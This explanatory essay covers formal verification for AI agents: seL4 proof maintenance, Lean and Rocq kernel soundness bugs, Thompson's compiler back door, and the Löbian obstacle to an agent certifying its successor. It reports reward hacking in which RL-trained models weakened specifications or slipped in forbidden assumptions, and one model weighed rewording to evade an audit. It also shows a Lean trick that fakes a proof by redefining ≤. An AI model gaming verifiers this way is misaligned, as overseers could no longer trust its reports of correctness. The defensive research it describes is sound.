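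To catch the duplicate records in AppWorld, Abrich added one line to the tests for each affected type of task. The new tests rejected all six faulty runs and accepted the six correct ones. But they covered only duplicates, so when Abrich applied them to older agent runs, they accepted one in which the agent had also started playing music without being asked.

A general rule that nothing else may change would catch the music, but it would also reject normal changes such as new timestamps, so someone has to list the exceptions. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes contracts for agents' tools that include frame conditions, and marks the ones its researchers had to supply because the tool's description didn't state them.

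Abrich wrote the planted errors after reading the verifiers' code, so the results do not show how often verifiers make such mistakes. They also do not show that missing or wrong work is generally easy to catch. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the official tests for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, accepted 44 of 133 deliberately damaged results.

This kind of audit takes a lot of work. Each WorkArena run took about 71 seconds, and the shared server allowed only one at a time. Checking every correct run against every verifier, including those for slightly altered tasks, would have taken about 60 hours, so Abrich ran only a selection of these checks. In another part of the study, only 36 of 84 planned comparisons produced usable results.

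The audit software had a fault as well. In nine WorkArena runs, it overwrote the verifier's expected value, and Abrich counted all nine as confirmed mistakes by the verifier. Abrich later found the fault by reading the code, withdrew that evidence and ran new comparisons with an added check for changes to the expected value. The new check flagged 54 runs, but it would have flagged them even without the old fault, so they do not show that the check would have caught that fault.

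## seL4: the cost of keeping a proof valid as a system changes

A proof describes one version of a system. If the system changes, somebody has to find out which parts of the proof still apply and replace the rest. The best records of how much work this takes come from seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers have kept its proof up to date since 2009.

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only the jobs that need full control of the machine, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Its main proof shows that the C code does only what a formal specification allows.

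### Twenty-seven lines of proof for each line of code

The first finished version of seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly code or the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel. The proof was 200,000 lines long and written in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) reports that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took 20.5. About nine of the proof's person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team estimated that a similar new kernel would take 8 person-years including its proof, while a standard estimating tool gives 4 for ordinary development without a proof.

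The proof also saved some work. Early users had found 16 defects in the C code, and the team found another 144 during the proof. After fixing these, the team no longer had to change the verified code to fix bugs.

The proof still kept growing. Klein, Andronick and colleagues reported more than 600,000 lines in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017), and Andronick reported a million in *The seL4 Verification Journey* (2022). Maintenance took less work than these totals suggest, because they include proofs of new security properties and proofs for new types of processor.

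### Small changes and expensive ones

The 2014 paper reports the effort that several individual changes took. The "fast path" in the table is a quicker route through the kernel for common messages.

| Change | Work to make it | Work to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2 to 3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
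| Fast path | Not stated | 5 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | Not stated | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

The amount of code changed is a poor predictor of the proof effort required. The last change in the table altered 12% of the kernel's prototype and added another 37%, and proving it took about 32% as much effort as all the earlier verification. Reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof.

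A capability is a token that gives a program permission to use something, and a reply capability lets it answer one message. The kernel creates the reply capability when the message arrives and deletes it after one use. The existing proof relied on strict conditions for creating and deleting capabilities, and adding reply capabilities made the kernel do both in many more places. Some of the conditions were false in those places, so the team had to change general statements about the kernel and prove them again for every operation. A team that made one such change a year would need a full-time person just to keep the proof valid.

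seL4's verified fast path took 227 processor cycles to deliver a message, while the team's best unverified version took 188. The team could have verified the faster version, but doing so was not worth the effort because many of its optimisations suited only one generation of processor.

Klein and colleagues looked for ways to predict proof effort from the seL4 records. Effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof, which grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement. They measured size by the number of definitions a statement depends on, so doubling that number would make the proof about four times as long.

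Klein and colleagues found this pattern after leaving out definitions that a proof never used. Without that adjustment, the relationship was usually much weaker. A later study found the pattern in only about 50 of about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs, although software verification was well represented in the sample. The seL4 analysis also dealt mainly with new proofs rather than with redoing existing ones. One developer wrote on the seL4 mailing list that predicting how much work it will take to redo a proof is "a bit of a black art".

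### Four reasons to certify again

Changes to the code are the easiest to notice, because the seL4 team runs the proof checker automatically after every saved change, and its output shows which parts of the proof no longer work.

A changed specification can require a new proof even if the program stays almost the same. seL4's specification originally left some of the kernel's choices open. The correctness theorem was true, but it was too weak to support a proof of confidentiality, meaning that one program cannot learn another's secrets. If a specification lets the kernel set a visible value to either 0 or 1, for example, the kernel can copy a secret bit into that value and still satisfy the specification. The team replaced the open choices with definite ones and repaired the correctness proof, which took 18.5 person-months.

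A change in the environment is harder to detect, because the old proof still passes the checker. The seL4 proofs rely on a simplified description of the processor that leaves out details such as caches and timing. On a different processor, that description may be wrong in ways that matter. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Ryan Barry explains that 64-bit Arm processors have registers that can still hold one program's data after the kernel has switched to another. Extending the security proofs to these processors required new proof techniques.

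The seL4 developers warn that not every proved property is available on every platform. A company that moves its product to a new circuit board could therefore lose a guarantee without changing its own software. Run-time monitors can detect some failures of a physical model, but sometimes too late, as in the braking example.

The fourth reason is a new version of the checker or its libraries. The seL4 proof repository contains edits from March 2022 labelled for Isabelle2021-1, a release of the proof assistant. Such an update can stop an old proof from running even though the theorem is still true, and repairing the proof then adds no assurance about the kernel. But if the update fixes a bug that let the checker accept invalid proofs, every proof the old version accepted needs checking again.

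These distinctions matter because bugs in verified systems tend to occur outside the verified part. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that ran across several computers and found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols. Most were at the interfaces with unverified software, such as the code that handled files and network messages, where the proofs relied on false assumptions.

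Three systems are too few to estimate a general bug rate. The results still suggest where to test after an update to the operating system or a library, since the proof will not detect problems that the update introduces.

### A proof per release or a proof per action

A simple formula gives the monthly cost of re-certification:

changes per month × share of certificates affected × certificates in use × cost of each new certificate.

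Suppose a company's bill-paying software relies on 40 proved statements, and engineers re-prove the affected ones before each release. There are four changes a month, each affecting 10% of the statements, and a new proof costs 1,000 euros. The monthly cost is

4 × 0.10 × 40 × 1,000 = 16,000 euros.

Now suppose an agent instead supplies a new certificate with each of 100,000 payments a month, at a cost of 0.02 euros each. Each certificate expires after one use, so a change affects only those still waiting at the gate. If there are 20 of these at any time, re-certification costs

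4 × 0.10 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.16 euros.

The company also has to pay 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000 euros for the certificates it would have needed anyway. With these invented figures, a proof per action is cheaper up to 800,000 payments a month.

The comparison leaves out the work of keeping the environment model up to date, which both designs require. If the payment provider raises its maximum fee from 2% to 3% and nobody updates the model for half a month, the agent will produce about 50,000 certificates that rely on the old fee. One of them could be for the earlier payment of 196, which could exceed its budget by 1.88 at the new fee. Generating a proof for each action keeps certificates current with the account balance much better than with the provider's terms.

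Keeping parts of a system separate can reduce the share of certificates that each change affects. The seL4 proof holds whatever programs run on the kernel, so replacing a program does not require a new kernel proof. Philipp Scholl of the engineering company ABB writes in another seL4 Summit abstract that ABB is evaluating a design with a similar aim, to let engineers update less critical software without disturbing the timing and isolation that certified safety functions depend on.

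### What AI can repair

AI could reduce the cost of each new certificate, and a sound checker will still reject its bad proofs.

In February 2026, researchers reported that an AI prover had proved 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project, compared with 27% for earlier attempts. That could save a lot of work, but people had already worked out what to prove. Maintenance often includes finding new statements to prove. For example, some conditions became false after the team added reply capabilities, so no prover could have repaired their proofs.

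Proof repair means fixing a broken proof instead of starting again. In *Baldur*, First and colleagues (2023) gave a language model failed Isabelle proofs and their error messages, which helped it prove more theorems. But these were failed attempts at new proofs, and repairing an old proof after a system has changed may be easier or harder. The old proof is a useful guide if its main idea still works.

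In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested AI on changes to real software. They wrote a formal specification of the correct behaviour for each of 500 problems reported in Python projects. To keep the proofs manageable, they verified only the new or changed code and used an axiom to describe each unchanged function that this code calls.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.0% of the problems according to the projects' tests. But when other AI systems searched for inputs on which its fixes behaved differently from the correct ones, only 58.2% of the problems still had a passing fix. Asking the model to write its own specification and prove that its code met that specification did not improve the test results.

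When Ma and colleagues supplied a correct specification, the share of fixes that passed the tests rose to 95.1% on average. The strictest scoring also required a proof and a match between the proved code and the submitted fix. The model still succeeded on 93.6% to 95.0% of the problems under that scoring, depending on the verification tool.

Only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote itself passed an audit. Most of those that failed described part of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest. This suggests that AI can already do much of the work when code changes under a fixed specification, but is much less reliable when the specification has to change too.

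SWE-Proof also shows what to keep for the next re-certification. Before accepting a problem into the benchmark, Ma and colleagues confirmed that the original faulty code failed verification, had AI systems attack the specification with other faulty programs, and tested each axiom against the real function. They plan to release the result of every check, along with the attacks and tests, so that others can rerun the checks.

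One of the problems was a histogram whose edges were cut off. The proof relies on an axiom that a function, in one of its modes, returns every point it receives. If a later version of the library dropped duplicate points, the axiom would be false, but the old proof would still pass. Rerunning the saved axiom tests might catch the change. Rerunning the old attacks would show whether a revised specification accepts a program that the previous one rejected. If maintainers also record the versions of the code, specification and checker beside each result, they can see which results are out of date.

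The axioms could still be false despite these checks. Random tests can miss an input that would expose an error, and the auditors were language models that may overlook the same errors as the model they were auditing.

### Which remembered facts to check again

Rerunning a saved test is easy, but finding out whether a customer has moved may require a phone call. An agent that remembers thousands of facts cannot confirm them all before every action. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that whether to act on a memory without checking it should depend on the action as well as on how reliable the memory seems.

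Suppose an agent remembers a delivery address that has a 5% chance of being wrong. Checking it costs 1 euro and gives the right answer nine times out of ten. Refusing to send the parcel costs 10 euros in lost business. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, assuming that a parcel sent to the wrong address is lost.

| Value of parcel | Send without checking | Check first | Refuse |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
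| 5 euros | 0.25 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 500 euros | 25 | 4.90 | 10 |
| 10,000 euros | 500 | 11 | 10 |

The agent should send the cheap parcel and check the address for the 500-euro one. It should neither check nor send the most valuable parcel. Even if the check confirmed the address, there would be a 0.58% chance that it was wrong, for an expected loss of 58 euros. The agent would refuse to send the parcel whatever the result, so the check would waste a euro. A more reliable check could make it worth checking and sending this parcel too.

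Wang and colleagues built a gate that lists the facts an action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and runs a check only if the result could change the decision. They tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. Compared with a fixed policy that had the same information, the gate spent 33.9% less on checks and let more actions go ahead (44.2% versus 38.8%). Neither approved a harmful action according to the main safety measure.

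Checking everything cost more than either and had a harmful-action rate of 23.7%. The test cases included checks that gave wrong answers and facts that no tool could check, so a policy that checks everything still needs a rule for when to refuse. In AppWorld, a simpler version of the gate cut the cost of checks by 21.3%, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks.

A proof-based gate could use the same method to decide when to refresh its records. Because the method balances expected losses, the gate will sometimes allow an action based on a fact that has a known chance of being wrong, and the certificate for that action holds only if the fact is true. The gate also cannot recheck a fact that nobody has listed. If the agent's list for a delivery includes the address but not the order's status, the agent may confirm the address and send the parcel even though the customer has cancelled the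 order.

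## Checking the proof checker: Lean and verified kernels

The gate in Proof-Carrying Contracts pays a hotel when Lean accepts a proof, and the seL4 developers likewise rely on Isabelle to check their proofs. Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants, large programs that check formal proofs and help people and AI systems write them.

A proof assistant is too big and changes too often for anyone to trust all of it. Much of it consists of tactics, procedures that search for proofs, and any user can write new ones. In Lean, a tactic produces a proof term, a complete record of the proof in a simple formal language, and a much smaller program called the kernel checks that term. If a faulty tactic produces a bad term, a sound kernel rejects it.

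HOL Light, another proof assistant, gets the same protection by letting only the kernel's functions create values of type "theorem". Its kernel is about 400 lines of code, compared with 23,000 for the condition generator that Special J's users had to trust.

The kernel checks only formal terms, though. Lean's parser reads what the author typed, and its elaborator fills in what the author left out, such as what kind of number "500" is. The kernel cannot check whether the resulting statement is the one a reader has in mind.

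### True theorems with the wrong meaning

Suppose an engineer wants to guarantee that payments never overdraw a budget of 500, and writes this in Lean:

```lean
theorem within_budget (spent price : Nat) :
    500 - (spent + price) ≥ 0 :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the one-step proof for every possible price, so the theorem doesn't rule out overspending, although it seems to. `Nat`, the type of natural numbers, has no negative values, so Lean's subtraction stops at zero. With 300 spent and a price of 1,960, Lean calculates 500 − 2,260 as 0, which satisfies the theorem. If the engineer had written `spent + price ≤ 500` instead, nobody could have proved it for that price.

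That was an honest mistake. A dishonest author can also change what the symbols mean:

```lean
instance : LE Nat := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩

theorem cheap : (700 : Nat) ≤ 500 := trivial
```

The first line gives ≤ a new meaning for natural numbers, under which every comparison is true. The kernel then correctly accepts the theorem.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four levels of checking:

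1. Two blue check marks in the editor show that the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem.
2. A command lists the axioms behind the theorem. If the proof uses an earlier theorem that somebody left unfinished, the check marks still appear, but the gap shows up in this list.
3. A program called lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again. This catches tactics that add a theorem to Lean's memory without having it checked.
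4. For the strictest check, somebody writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and checks it outside, with Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both. It also confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one.

The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, so a gate for an AI agent should use the fourth level. Comparator would reject `cheap`, because ≤ has its usual meaning in the trusted file. It would accept `within_budget` if the engineer had put that statement there. The last question in *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who claim a new proof, is whether the work proves what its author says it does, and someone who understands the subject has to answer it.

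### Compiled code and the runtime

The kernel calculates slowly, so Lean also lets a proof run compiled code and take the result as an axiom. The trusted base then includes Lean's compiler and any faster replacements programmers have written for slow functions. According to the manual, such a proof can be invalid whenever the compiled code and the kernel would get different results. Lean4checker and comparator cannot check these proofs because they lack access to the compiler.

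A disagreement of this kind came to light in September 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean putting blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The security company found the fault while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. It was in a function that cuts a piece out of a string, and Lean's release notes describe a mismatch between the function's logical definition and the code that runs. Every stable version up to 4.33.1 was affected, but Trail of Bits stresses that the fault was not in the kernel.

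Lean programs also depend on the runtime, which manages their memory. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a crafted 156-byte ZIP file that could corrupt memory through a verified ZIP library. The runtime allocated 23 bytes and then tried to read the largest number of bytes the processor can represent.

### Bugs in the Lean and Rocq kernels

A kernel bug is worse if it allows a proof of False, the statement that is never true, because every other statement can then be proved. Lean's developers fixed several such bugs from July 2026 (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*) to September 2026 (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*). The table lists six of them. Nanoda is an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

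| What went wrong | Who found it | Fixed in 2026 | What protected users before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definition could contain a variable that nothing defined | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 July | Comparator |
| The kernel did not check an unused part of some data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | 28 July | An up-to-date nanoda |
| The kernel did not recognise that some types might be propositions | Not named in the release notes | 10 August | Nanoda |
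| The result of a comparison depended on earlier comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | 14 September | Nanoda |
| If the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it assumed not and skipped a check | Selsam, with the same models | 14 September | Probably Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
| A 32-bit counter overflowed in the runtime | Selsam, with the same models | 14 September | Any checker that does not use Lean's runtime |

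Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists two more soundness bugs, which comparator already blocked. The release notes give the date of each fix but not when the bug was introduced, so it is hard to tell how long most of these bugs were in the code.

The comparison bug arose because the kernel saved time by grouping expressions it had found equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it treated a and c as equal too. But its comparison method sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so a direct comparison of a and c could have failed. An attacker could therefore change the kernel's answer by choosing which comparisons it made first, and an OpenAI agent used this to construct two different proofs of False.

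The July bug that Kumar found attracted the most attention. On 25 July, Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour, according to Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

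When one data type contains another, the kernel builds a helper type to process it. If the outer type had a parameter that its data didn't use, the helper type dropped that parameter, so the kernel never checked the value given for it. Lean's ordinary input route caught the error, so an attacker had to send the definition directly to the kernel. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the attack worked even through comparator.

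Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, has had similar problems. The project's own list of critical bugs since version 8.0 includes some that its developers had not fixed. Several recent bugs were in the guard checker, the part of the kernel that checks that every recursive function finishes. Without this check, a function could "prove" any statement by calling itself forever.

The guard checker normally requires each recursive call to work on a smaller piece of the input. Three security advisories describe ways round this:

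- Two functions could call each other with a growing input, because the checker looked only at calls from a function to itself. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* says this affected versions from 8.20 until 9.2.0.
- A function could pass itself to a second recursive function, which then called it on an input that was not smaller. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* lists every version before 9.2.0 as affected.
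- A function could use an equality between two types to change the checker's record of which pieces counted as smaller. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* includes 9.2.0 itself.

The advisories credit Tristan Stérin, Yann Leray and Jonathan Brossard. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes in discussing the Collatz case.

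### A second checker

Kumar's false proof also passed a version of nanoda that was a week out of date. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel had missed, but it failed to check a type name elsewhere. The part that Lean never inspected contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

The earlier estimate was that two checkers with unrelated errors would both accept one bad proof in a million. It assumed that bad proofs arrive at random, so it does not apply to an attacker who knows a bug in each checker and can build one proof that exploits both. The second checker still makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs two bugs instead of one. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

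The Lean Kernel Arena tests proof checkers on valid and invalid proofs. In its *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, the proof file contains a false rule for calculating with natural numbers. A checker should derive the rule independently and compare the result with the supplied rule. If it compares the supplied rule with itself instead, any rule passes. The checker Nanoda accepted the false proof until its developer fixed the checker.

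According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, an experimental version of nanoda rejected all 49 invalid tests and accepted 100 of 102 valid ones. Running it alongside nanoda would add little independent checking, because the two share most of their code. Even unrelated checkers share parts of the trusted base, including Lean's logic, the trusted statement, and the sandbox and other software in comparator.

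### Proofs about checkers

A proof can rule out whole classes of bugs that tests might miss. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) wrote a complete checker for Lean in Lean itself, so that people could prove theorems about its code. The checker can check mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro also wrote a formal description of Lean's logic and used it to prove parts of the checker correct.

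The proof is unfinished, and the unproved parts can still contain bugs. Carneiro had copied the method for handling data types from the official kernel, so Lean4Lean inherited the bug behind the false Collatz disproof. Even if the proof were finished, users would have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime, and whatever checked the proof. If Lean's own kernel checked it, a kernel bug could cause the kernel to accept a false claim of correctness.

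John Harrison faced the same circularity in 2006, when he used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel. A consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own soundness, so he wrote two proofs. In the first, he used the ordinary logic to prove a weaker version of it sound. In the second, he proved the ordinary logic sound using a stronger version, with an added axiom that provides a much larger collection of sets.

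Harrison's result relies on the extra axiom, the HOL Light program that checked the proof, and the match between his model and the real code. The model also left out the rules for adding definitions. The result was still useful, because an honest mathematician who tries to verify a faulty kernel is much more likely to get stuck, and so find the fault, than to exploit it by accident. This is less reassuring when an AI system searches for the proof.

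In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented Candle, a version of HOL Light with a soundness proof that extends to its machine code. The proof shows that every theorem the running program exports is valid in higher-order logic. It covers the kernel, the definitions that Harrison left out, and the translation into machine code by CakeML, a verified compiler.

The researchers carried out the proof in HOL4, a related proof assistant, so users of Candle have to trust HOL4's kernel. They also have to trust the operating system, the physical processor and the formal description of that processor, and accept a strong assumption about sets, similar to Harrison's. They don't have to trust Candle's source code or compiler, but a person still has to read the theorem Candle prints and decide whether it states the intended claim.

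Carneiro's Metamath Zero makes the checker and its proof language as simple as possible. Theorem statements go in a short file for people to read, and proofs go in a separate binary file for the checker. The proofs contain enough detail that checking takes time roughly proportional to their length. In 2019 Carneiro reported that the system could check the main Metamath library, which covers a large part of undergraduate mathematics, in under 200 milliseconds.

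His longer-term aim was to prove the checker's own machine code correct in Metamath Zero and then use it to check other proof systems. That proof would still rely on a description of the processor. Using the checker to verify itself would also be circular, but the format is simple enough for sceptical readers to write their own checker and run it on the proof. They would still have to trust the logic and read the statement file.

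### A back door that is not in the source code

Reading a checker's source code does not help if the compiler changes it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how this could happen in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler that recognised two programs:

1. When it compiled the login program, it added a secret password.
2. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it added both tricks to the new compiler.

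The attacker can then delete the malicious source code. Anyone who inspects the compiler's source finds nothing wrong, but each new version compiled with the old one still has the back door. A similar compiler could recognise a proof checker and make it accept any proof that contained a secret number.

David A. Wheeler proposed a test for this attack in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. The tester needs the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler from somewhere else:

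1. Use the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The result should behave as the source says, although its machine code will look different.
2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and compiled itself from this source, the two files should be identical. If it contains Thompson's back door, they should differ, because the second compiler would not have inserted the back door. The test requires that the suspect compiler always produce the same output from the same input and that the second compiler not contain the same back door. It does not detect malicious instructions in the source itself.

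CakeML's developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, as a series of proof steps, so the resulting machine code came with a proof that it matched the source. An attacker could still target the compiler that built HOL4.

### Models that learn to satisfy the verifier

Training can also teach an AI system to look for weaknesses in its checker. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to write code and proofs together. They used Dafny and Nagini, two verifiers that break a program's specification into smaller statements called proof obligations and pass them to an automatic solver.

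If the verifier's approval earns a reward, a model can get it dishonestly by weakening the specification or by telling the solver to assume the statement it was supposed to prove. The researchers therefore ran a separate audit on every submission, and its result overrode the verifier's. The audit compared the specification with the original and searched the program for unchecked assumptions. The score was

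Ω − 1 (if the specification changed) − 3 (if there was a forbidden assumption) + 2 (if the whole program passed honestly),

where Ω is a weighted share of the obligations proved, between 0 and 1. An honest attempt with Ω = 0.6 scores 0.6. One that reaches Ω = 1 with a forbidden assumption scores −2, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

Before training, about a tenth to nearly half of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model. Ma and colleagues attribute these failures to rewritten specifications. By the end of training, the largest model's failures had fallen to almost zero, and the share of unfamiliar DafnyBench coding problems it solved with an honest proof had risen from 66.1% to 93.5%.

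Ma and colleagues do not give a separate rate of unchecked assumptions for these problems. In later runs, where the model also had to fix the original software, the audit found no forbidden assumptions in any submission. In another run, one problem's specification was impossible to satisfy. The model worked this out and added an assumption, and the verifier reported that every obligation was proved. After the audit rejected the program, the model considered whether different wording would get past the check.

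The experiment does not show how much cheating the audit prevented, because the simpler reward that Ma and colleagues tested also went only to honest proofs. The audit can detect any change to the specification, because the correct one is known, but it can recognise a forbidden assumption only if somebody has put that type on its list.

Lean makes such an audit easier because it has a command that lists the axioms a proof depends on, and unfinished proofs and added assumptions normally appear among them. But this command is not part of the kernel, and Rute (2025) recommended against relying on it because it is user-interface code that may have bugs. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, which compares a submitted proof with a required statement, trusts Lean's environment in order to run faster. Its documentation warns that a creative adversary could exploit this, and recommends slower, isolated tools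 for untrusted proofs.

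## Can a system certify its own replacement?

When Lean's developers fixed the kernel bugs of 2026, people decided each time that the new kernel could replace the old one. An AI system that improves its own software might have to make these decisions itself. Its gate would require a certificate for installing a new agent or checker, as it does for any other action, and that certificate would have to cover everything the replacement might later do.

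An agent cannot list in advance the actions of a successor smarter than itself. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to a paper by its researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent has to reason in general terms instead, for example from the fact that its successor acts only on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares call this Vingean reflection.

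### Löb's theorem

Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so a program can encode them as numbers. A theory T that includes enough arithmetic can therefore express statements about its own proofs. Let □φ stand for the statement that T contains a proof of φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is about any such theory whose axioms a program can list. If T is consistent, T cannot prove that it is consistent, or in other words that □(0 = 1) is false. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general:

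if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The statement □φ → φ means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Anyone who trusts T believes this for every φ, but T can prove it only when T can also prove φ itself.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because checking a proof is a calculation.
- T proves that □φ and □(φ → ψ) together imply □ψ.
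- T proves that □φ implies □□φ.

It also uses a self-referential sentence ψ, constructed by Gödel's method, for which T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. Reason within T, and assume □ψ. T proves that ψ implies □ψ → φ, so the first two facts give □(□ψ → φ).
2. The third fact gives □□ψ, and the second then gives □φ.
3. Since T proves □φ → φ, φ follows. T therefore proves □ψ → φ.
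4. This statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. By the first fact, T also proves □ψ. Together with step 3, this gives a proof of φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is 0 = 1. If T proved that it contains no proof of 0 = 1, it would also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and so, by Löb's theorem, it would prove 0 = 1.

Machines have also checked the second theorem. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (Coquand, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude formalised it in the proof assistant Agda and later formalised another proof, based on the paradox of the surprise examination.

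### Why the old agent refuses the new one

Suppose the agent has spent 300 of its budget of 500 and makes a payment only if it has a proof in T that the payment is safe. It plans to install a new agent that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. Let Safe(p) mean that a payment of p keeps total spending within 500 at any fee up to 2%.

By examining the new agent's code, the old agent can prove in T that

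if the new agent pays p, then □Safe(p).

To certify the installation, it needs to prove that

if the new agent pays p, then Safe(p).

The missing step is □Safe(p) → Safe(p), for every p. For a payment of 196, T can prove this because it can prove Safe(196) directly. A payment of 197 could exceed the budget, and T can prove that it is unsafe. If T also proved the missing step for 197, it could prove that it contains no proof of Safe(197). Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, T could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if T is consistent.

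The old agent cannot rule out that T contains a contradiction and that the new agent will use it to justify paying 197. It therefore refuses to install an agent that follows the same rule as itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They were looking for agents that would approve building very similar agents, which would approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

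*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers a design in which an untrusted component suggests an action with a proof, in a formal theory T, that the action is at least as good as a default. A verifier checks the proof and runs the default if the proof fails. The people who build the first agent can justify this design because they believe that whatever T proves is true, but the agent cannot give the same argument within T.

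Fallenstein and Soares show that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the change is an improvement. The machine cannot prove that a successor with the same theory is reliable. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than carrying on as it is, because if its theory were inconsistent, carrying on might lead it to accept any plan, including, by luck, the best one.

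### The button that never gets pressed

An obvious remedy is to add the missing trust to T as axioms, with a separate axiom □φ → φ for each φ. T cannot express this trust in a single sentence such as "everything T proves is true", because no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true statements of arithmetic. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) covers this result, due to Alfred Tarski, alongside Löb's.

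One can use self-reference to build a theory with all these axioms about itself. By Löb's theorem, that theory proves every statement, including 0 = 1 and Safe(197), so its certificates are worthless.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice again with its code unchanged. The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will eventually get pressed, so waiting seems safe. The later self reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed.

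If T is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the agent cannot complete this argument and presses the button. Its inability to trust its later self prevents endless delay here, but also blocks good upgrades. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to allow the upgrades without allowing the delay.

A deadline avoids the paradox, because on the last day the agent has no later self to rely on. The travel contract has a 30-day deadline for closing.

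### Theories that run out

A theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Let T₀ be ZFC, and build each Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ an axiom "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven replacements, the latest agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another in this way.

Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand replacements, but each would still use a weaker theory than its predecessor. People would also have to accept the strongest theory at the start. The usual argument that all these theories are consistent assumes an inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite set that ZFC cannot prove exists.

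Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each one can prove the next reliable, but only for claims that a program could refute by finding a single counterexample. "Total spending never exceeds 500" is a claim of this type. If a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves such a claim, the claim must be true, because otherwise the theory could also prove the counterexample by calculation, which would be a contradiction. "Somebody eventually presses the button" is not of this type, because no single moment can refute it.

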